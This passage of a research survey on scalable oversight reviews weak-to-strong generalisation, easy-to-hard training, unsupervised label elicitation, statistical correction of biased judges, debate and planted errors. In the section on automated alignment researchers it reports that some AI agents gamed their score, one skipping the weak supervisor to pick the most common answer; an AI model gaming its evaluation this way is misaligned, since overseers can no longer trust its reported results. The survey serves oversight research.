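If the missing information comes from prior knowledge, weak labels should work only on models that have enough of that knowledge. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of versions of two families of language models, saved at different points in pre-training. Early versions failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pre-training went on. In their mathematical model, a student that starts from random parameters cannot learn a hard concept even from true labels, while a pretrained student improves at first and then stops at a limit set by the supervisor's systematic bias.

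Another approach is to use only the weak labels that are likely to be right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. They trained this network on one labelled dataset, used it to score the weak model's answers on another, and trained the student on the highest-scoring answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

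| Student and supervisor | No training | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B and OLMo2-1B, general knowledge | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-0.6B, general knowledge | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, competition mathematics | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |

Filtered weak labels worked almost as well as true ones, although in two of the three cases unfiltered labels came close too. The filter keeps mainly easy examples, so part of its success comes from learning from easy tasks. In most areas, about 95% to 98% of the labels it kept were correct, but on the harder mathematics problems only 69% were. The filter also did worse when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead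 predict which questions the student can answer by itself, and replace the weak labels on those questions with its answers.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, students trained in the ordinary way often performed worse than their weak supervisors when the data changed. The paper's own method, which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, did much better.

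AI systems can now search for better methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent a week tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, two areas they had not used to develop it. Their second-best method made coding performance worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

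The agents could submit each idea to a server that returned the share of the gap recovered. Calculating that share requires true labels, so nobody could run such a server for tasks people can't judge. Some agents also gamed the score. One skipped the weak supervisor and had the student pick the most common answer, which was usually correct.

### Training on easy tasks only

Developers could also train only on easy tasks, which people judge reliably. This approach is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*, and two studies from 2024 made it look promising. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues found better generalisation to harder problems in models that judge answers than in models that write them, which would help developers who need a model to review answers.

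Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are more sceptical. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them, divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Models improved most on levels close to the one they had trained on, and less on levels further away. On distant levels, accuracy sometimes fell below what it had been before fine-tuning. On a broad knowledge test, training on the easiest level helped with the next few levels, but performance fell quickly from about the middle of the range.

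These levels measure difficulty for language models, and they hardly correlated with human measures of difficulty such as school grade. The strongest correlation for any measure was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics dataset. The gap that matters for supervision is between tasks people can judge and tasks they can't. A set of tasks that are easy for people may include many that are hard for the model, which would make the jump from easy to hard tasks smaller than the results of Kordi and colleagues suggest.

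The training method also seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small graph problems helped with larger ones for every method except ordinary fine-tuning, which is the only method Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning did best. But in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), reinforcement learning on easier problems did not carry over to harder ones, whereas training on the hardest problems also helped with easy ones.

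### Letting the model label its own data

If a model already represents the right answers, it may not need external labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *internal coherence maximisation*, which searches for the set of labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole. The score for a set of labels is

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

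Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each example's label, given all the other labelled examples. It is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model has learned. Contradictions are simple logical conflicts between labels, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Penalising them prevents trivial solutions like labelling everything "true". The constant α sets the balance between mutual predictability and this penalty.

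Trying every combination of labels is impossible, so the algorithm builds up the set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent pair of labels with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score improves. If it doesn't, keep it only with a small probability that shrinks over time.
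5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes revisiting earlier labels.

Llama models fine-tuned on the resulting labels were 77.0% accurate at checking school mathematics, compared with 78.1% for true labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The method was 68.0% accurate at predicting which of two helpful answers people prefer, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from individual people. It also worked for telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, which people judge poorly. People were right 60% of the time and the model about 80%, the same as with true labels.

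The researchers then used the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers, fitted a reward model to them, and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. A third reward model gave these scores, so they measure which answers that model rates highly, and those answers may not be correct.

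Wrong labels from this method also did less harm than the same number of random errors. This is compatible with the finding that random errors do little harm, because that depends on having enough labelled examples for the errors to cancel out, and the model here had too few in its prompt. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect that their labels work better because they fit the model's own understanding of the task, so even the wrong ones point to the right concept.

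The method can only bring out concepts already salient to the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing. More data also reduces its advantage. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) reports that simpler methods nearly matched training on true labels with about 2,000 examples but not with 30,000, probably because large sets of true labels teach the model something new.

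### Stress tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested such methods under less convenient conditions. The tests covered a less compute-intensive relative of internal coherence maximisation, in which a model repeatedly relabels its own examples, and *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Some probes learned without labels, by looking for a direction in the activations that separates statements from their negations. Another learned from easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. No method was reliable in all the tests.

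*Other noticeable features.* The researchers showed models one correct and one incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation or a change of tense did much less harm. When the prompt asked whether a collection of political claims were true, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

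Unbalanced data is a serious concern for novel work, because a model might get nearly all of it wrong. In one test, models had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing examples that were 99% or 100% safe. Only the probe trained on number comparisons did well. It ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one 87% of the time with a large model, but 67% with a smaller one. On mathematics, though, some probes worked well even when all the examples were incorrect.

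The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give the political questions middling scores, but all the methods gave scores about as confident for politics as for mathematics. A developer could not use such scores to tell which novel questions the model can answer.

Combining several probes, or adding easy labels to the methods that otherwise use no labels, only partly solved these problems. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or training on a weaker model's labels, so their results don't rule those out. Their main worry is that developers wouldn't notice such failures, because they would use these methods where they have no true labels to check the results against.

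### Correct or human-approved

In all these approaches, a model trained on easy labels could learn either what is correct or what a human reviewer would approve. The two are almost always the same on easy tasks, so both fit the labels equally well. Burns and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that calls a model that learns what a reviewer would approve a *human simulator*, because it predicts what a person would say about an answer.

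The five-tier example shows how little the labels help. The table gives the share of reviewers' labels that each rule agrees with.

| Rule | Tiers A to C | All tiers | True error over all tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 59% | 70.5% | 50% |
| Accept what is correct | 86% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Accept what most reviewers approve | 86% | 86.5% | 20% |

Labels from all tiers together favour the human simulator by a wide margin. Leaving out tiers D and E removes this bias toward the wrong rule, but the remaining labels fit both rules equally well. More labels from tiers A to C, or even perfectly clean ones, would not change this, because both rules assign the same label to every answer in those tiers. The model's prior tendencies then determine which rule it learns.

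The evidence about those tendencies is mixed. Internal coherence maximisation did well on TruthfulQA, where many people believe the wrong answer, so the labels it found did not just follow popular belief. But the model may have been trained on written corrections of these misconceptions, whereas nobody has written down the right answers to truly novel problems. By contrast, models in the stress tests often followed a character's opinion or a political leaning instead of the truth, and students copied their supervisor almost completely when the prompt included its opinion.

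Checking labels for logical consistency sometimes helps. If reviewers approve two contradictory answers to the same question, as they might in tier E, a consistent set of labels cannot match both approvals. But a misconception that people hold consistently passes this check, and Shrivastava and colleagues expect their simple methods to fail where such beliefs are prominent in the model. To rule out the human simulator with labels, developers need some examples that reviewers would misjudge but whose right answers the developers know.

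## Adding trusted, partial or assisted labels on hard tasks

For examples that reviewers would misjudge, developers need *trusted labels*, which they have good reason to treat as correct, for instance because specialists spent days on the task or a computer checked the proof. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of a trusted label at about 16 times that of an AI judge's score, and the ratio would be far higher for a task that takes a specialist days. Developers need to know how few trusted labels are enough and whether cheaper information can replace some of them.

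### Measuring the flip rates directly

With trusted labels for some of the answers in a tier, a developer can count how many of the wrong ones reviewers approve and how many of the right ones they reject. This needs neither anchor points nor independent reviewers. If reviewers approve a share a of m wrong answers, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(a(1 − a) / m)

In tier D of the five-tier example, estimating the false approval rate with a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 350 wrong answers, and estimating the false rejection rate with the same margin takes about 70 right ones. Half the answers are right, but nobody knows in advance which, so finding 350 wrong ones takes about 700 trusted labels.

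A developer can then use the flip rates to correct the share of answers that reviewers approve. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the uncertainty of this correction for AI judges. With unlimited verdicts, and trusted labels for m₀ wrong and m₁ right answers, the variance of the corrected share p is approximately

[(1 − p)² · a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² · r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − r − a)²

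The next table applies both formulas to the five tiers using a margin of 5 points. The last column assumes equal numbers of trusted right and wrong answers.

| Tier | Wrong answers needed to measure false approvals | Trusted labels needed to estimate the share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 |
| B | 250 | 280 |
| C | 380 | 910 |
| D | 350 | 2,350 |
| E | 70 | No number is enough |

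Ignoring the reviewers and putting trusted labels on about 380 random answers would give the same precision in every tier. The correction therefore needs fewer trusted labels than direct labelling in tiers A and B, but more in tiers C and D. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even in the most favourable case, when half the answers are right, a judge's two error rates, if equal, must be below about 15% for the correction to beat direct labelling. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, met the condition, although one did on another benchmark.

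Training a classifier needs less precision than measuring a share. In tier D, any approval-rate cut-off between 65% and 95% separates right answers from wrong ones. If each answer's approval rate is already known, estimating the flip rates from one verdict on each of 20 right and 20 wrong answers puts the cut-off in that range about 98% of the time. In tier E, about 40 right and 40 wrong answers would be enough to show that their approval rates differ by less than ten points or so, and the developer would then know to stop relying on the verdicts there.

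The trusted labels must come from the same tier as the answers under review. Lee and colleagues' correction lets the share of right answers differ between the trusted set and the answers under review, but it assumes the flip rates are the same in both. If a developer measures the flip rates on tiers A to C, the average false approval rate is 23%. With those rates, the correction estimates that 79% of answers are right in tier D and 100% in tier E, while the true figure is 50% in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 trusted pairs to correct an AI model's judgements of similarity on 65,704 pairs, and lists constant error rates among its assumptions.

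Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can reverse their ranking. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. An AI judge could assess the weaker model's answers moderately well but was close to useless on the better model's. With one pair of error rates for both models, the corrected comparison put the better model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

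*Prediction-powered inference* is more stable when the judge is poor. It starts from the average of the trusted labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, with a weight that shrinks to zero as the verdicts become uninformative. In Fiedler's biology test, it got the direction of the lead right, though it estimated the size at 15 points. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) makes the adjustment separately within groups chosen in advance, which could be bands of difficulty.

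### Correcting AI feedback with human labels

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the training loss without estimating flip rates. Their main method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. An AI judge labels a large set of comparisons, and people also label a small set that the AI judge has labelled. The corrected loss is

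loss on AI labels, large set − (loss on AI labels, small set − loss on human labels, small set)

The part in brackets estimates how much the AI's mistakes distort the loss. If the two sets contain similar comparisons, the two AI terms cancel on average, leaving the loss on human labels. This works whether or not the AI's errors depend on difficulty, so the method needs no transition matrix. It also works in tier E, but the human labels then have to supply all the information.

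More accurate AI labels reduce the number of human labels needed. Xia and colleagues prove that the loss of reward from having few human labels scales with √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate at which the AI disagrees with people. Cutting disagreement from 40% to 10% therefore reduces this loss as much as collecting four times as many human labels.

The framework treats human preferences as the truth, so if people and the AI judge make the same mistake, the difference between their labels is zero and the correction leaves the mistake in place. The method also needs human labels on the kinds of answers the model now writes. If the labelled answers came from another model, the method can reweight them, provided that the other model was reasonably likely to produce each answer the current model might give. It doesn't reweight prompts, so if people label only the tasks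 they can judge, the correction contains no information about tiers D and E.

In the main tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct label on a random 20% of examples. Without the corrections, an AI judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 65.0% of the time. The corrections raised this to 78.8%, close to the 80.4% for a model trained entirely on correct labels. Random flips are a mild form of noise, but the method also helped when a weak AI model supplied the labels and a stronger one replaced the human labelers. The two models agreed on only 62% of comparisons, and the win rate rose from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% for labels from the stronger model alone. None of these tests includes a model trained only on the small trusted set, so they do not show how much the other labels contributed.

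### Knowing which tasks are hard

A developer might not need trusted labels if they can find out which tasks get unreliable feedback. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, argues that an oracle that flags those tasks is enough. In the paper's model, a share α of tasks is hard. Two possible worlds, plus and minus, have the same rewards on easy tasks and opposite rewards on hard ones. On a hard task, a label favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in the plus world and ½ − ε in the minus world. On easy tasks, labels are coin flips.

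Let γ be the average reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong world. Gaikwad proves that without the oracle, any learner that asks for n labels loses, in the worse of the two worlds, at least

(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

With the oracle, the paper claims that a learner can bring its expected loss down to η with an average of at most

ln(γ/η) / (2αε²)

queries. For α = 10%, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and η = 0.01, that is about 1,500 queries, of which 150 fall on hard tasks. The learner is supposed to take a majority vote of the labels on those 150 tasks to find out which world it is in.

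The definitions do not support this. Take a hard task where action A is better in the plus world and action B in the minus world, with ε = 0.1.

| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Better action | A | B |
| Labels that favour the better action | 60% | 40% |
| Labels that favour A | 60% | 60% |

The better action and the direction of the bias reverse together, so the labels look identical in both worlds. Gaikwad's proof gives the labels an average of ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other, but that is true only if each label records whether it favoured the better action, and the learner does not know which action is better. With only these labels, the learner can do no better than guess. Its loss in the worse world is at least γ/2, however many labels it collects and whether or not it has the oracle. The upper bound fails, and the published lower bound, though still true, is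 much too weak because it falls towards zero as n grows.

Changing the definitions does not fix the argument. A majority vote would work if labels leaned towards the better action in both worlds, but the feedback would then be noisy rather than misleading. If the better action were the same in both worlds and only the bias reversed, the learner could tell from the labels which world it was in, but it would have no use for that knowledge.

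Correct labels on some hard tasks would show whether the bias in the feedback favours or opposes the truth. In the two-world model, one such label is enough because all the hard tasks reverse together. Real tasks may not be so uniform. By the formula behind the paper's vote, a developer would need about 150 trusted labels on a group of hard tasks to determine the direction of a bias of ε = 0.1 with at most a 5% chance of error. Gaikwad suggests using "adjudicated comparisons" to estimate the size of the bias, which amounts to using trusted labels. Flagging hard tasks still helps because it shows where to use these labels. Without flags, if α is 10% and tasks are chosen at random, nine in ten trusted labels would go to easy tasks. The paper also proposes simulations of the bounds but reports no results from them.

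### Ruling out wrong answers

A specialist who cannot solve a problem may still be able to rule out one answer. A cardiologist might say that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use these exclusions, called *complementary labels*, to measure an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each of the K options has its own specialist. For every question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary one.

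If q is the share of complementary labels for which the AI avoids the excluded option, its accuracy is

A = (K − 1) · q − (K − 2)

When the AI is right, it always avoids the excluded option. When it is wrong, it picks the excluded option with probability 1/(K − 1), because each wrong option is equally likely to be the excluded one. With four options, an AI that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time is therefore 70% accurate.

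A complementary label is in effect a noisy label with a known transition matrix. The matrix has zeros on the diagonal, because a competent specialist never rules out the right answer, and 1/(K − 1) everywhere else. The random choice of specialist fixes these values, so nobody has to estimate them.

But each complementary label contains less information than an ordinary one. To match the precision of n ordinary labels takes

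(1 + (K − 2)/A) · n

complementary ones. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, that is about 3.9 times as many. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many, so the method becomes expensive on tasks that the AI usually gets wrong.

Yin and colleagues tested this on existing benchmarks. With equal numbers of labels, estimates from complementary labels varied much more between runs than those from ordinary labels, with standard deviations of 12.5 and 1.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. A weighted combination of 300 ordinary labels and a larger number of complementary ones gave an accuracy estimate of 78.0%, the same as the accuracy measured with all the ordinary labels. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the combination gave 91.9% and all the ordinary labels gave 92.7%. They also used complementary labels to score candidate designs in an automated search for AI agents,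 and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

In the experiments, all the complementary labels came from known answers, so the results do not show how often real specialists would exclude the right option. Even modest errors would distort the accuracy estimate. If specialists wrongly ruled out their own option in 20% of the cases where it is correct, an AI that is 70% accurate on four-option questions would appear to be 59% accurate. The method also requires the right answer to be among the options, which is hard to guarantee on novel problems. It does not make the task easier for a reviewer who only approves or rejects, because ruling out one verdict is the same as giving the other.

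### A critic for the judge

Another approach is to help the original reviewers make fewer mistakes, which trusted and complementary labels don't do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and another copy acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

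The table shows how often each model could solve the tasks by itself, and how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Tasks | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 |
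| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

For the three pairs that benefited, debate lowered the false approval rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false rejection rate about the same. In the five-tier example, a ten-point cut would lower false approvals in tier D to 55%, so most reviewers would still be wrong. It would lower them to 85% in tier E, where the verdicts would begin to carry some information.

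Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between pairs to two conditions: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the pairs that benefited, and neither held for the other two. With the critic, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 16–31% of its correct verdicts, down from 67–82% without it. Five pairs are too few to establish the rule, and developers need trusted labels to find out whether a critic beats their judge on a new kind of task.

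Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict, so a single critique may be nearly as useful as a full debate, and it takes less work.

The study does not show whether the benefit lasts as the gap in ability grows. The Gemini pair had by far the widest gap and still gained 14 points, while two pairs with much narrower gaps gained nothing. But the tasks also differed, and no judge faced increasingly strong debaters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that did vary the gap. In that study, debate did best of four kinds of oversight at a given gap, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

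Evidence on human judges is weaker. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his earlier work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) described a trial in which people looked for faulty programs with or without an AI critic. They were more accurate on average with the critic, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### When nobody holds a trusted label

On an entirely new task, perhaps no one can supply a trusted label, reliably rule out an option or test whether the critic works. Leike expects developers to eventually run out of better experts to hire. Three substitutes can provide part of the missing information.

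*Delayed outcomes.* Sometimes the label arrives later, when a program crashes or an experiment succeeds. But people mostly act on the answers they approved. In tier D, 41% of approved answers would turn out to be wrong, but we can't calculate either flip rate from this figure without knowing how many rejected answers were right. Where failure does little harm, we could estimate that number by trying out a random sample of rejected answers. This doesn't work for Leike's example of finding out whether an AI agent's plan would harm someone, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that in safety research the outcome may come too late.

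*Checkable sub-results.* A reviewer who cannot judge a whole argument may be able to check one calculation in it, or run a program on a single input that the critic says will break it. Failing a check on a necessary step shows that the answer is wrong as it stands, but passing is only weak evidence that it is right. The developer can use the answers that fail to measure how often reviewers approve wrong answers, but the errors in these answers may be easier to spot than those in other wrong answers. Suppose that checks catch 30% of the wrong answers in tier D, and that reviewers approve 40% of those and 76% of the others. Reviewers still approve 65% of the wrong answers overall, but the developer would estimate 40% and set the cut-off at 67.5%. The learner would then accept all the wrong answers that the checks missed.

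*Planted errors*, which Leike calls tampers, are flaws that someone deliberately adds to an AI's answer. Even if nobody knows how good the original was, the altered version is very probably worse, so the pair has a trusted label. At OpenAI, people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and used the results to train critics, which then missed far fewer bugs. However, the critics were tested on the same kind of planted bugs they were trained on, and Leike warns that it is difficult to make such errors natural. He suggests training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible.

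Planted errors can work even if they imitate real ones imperfectly. In tier D, where reviewers approve 65% of real wrong answers, the resulting cut-off is high enough as long as the planted errors fool more than 35% of reviewers. Obvious flaws would fool fewer than that, and the learner would then accept every wrong answer in the tier. Planted errors reveal only false approvals. Measuring false rejections requires answers known to be right, which are not available for problems that no one has solved.
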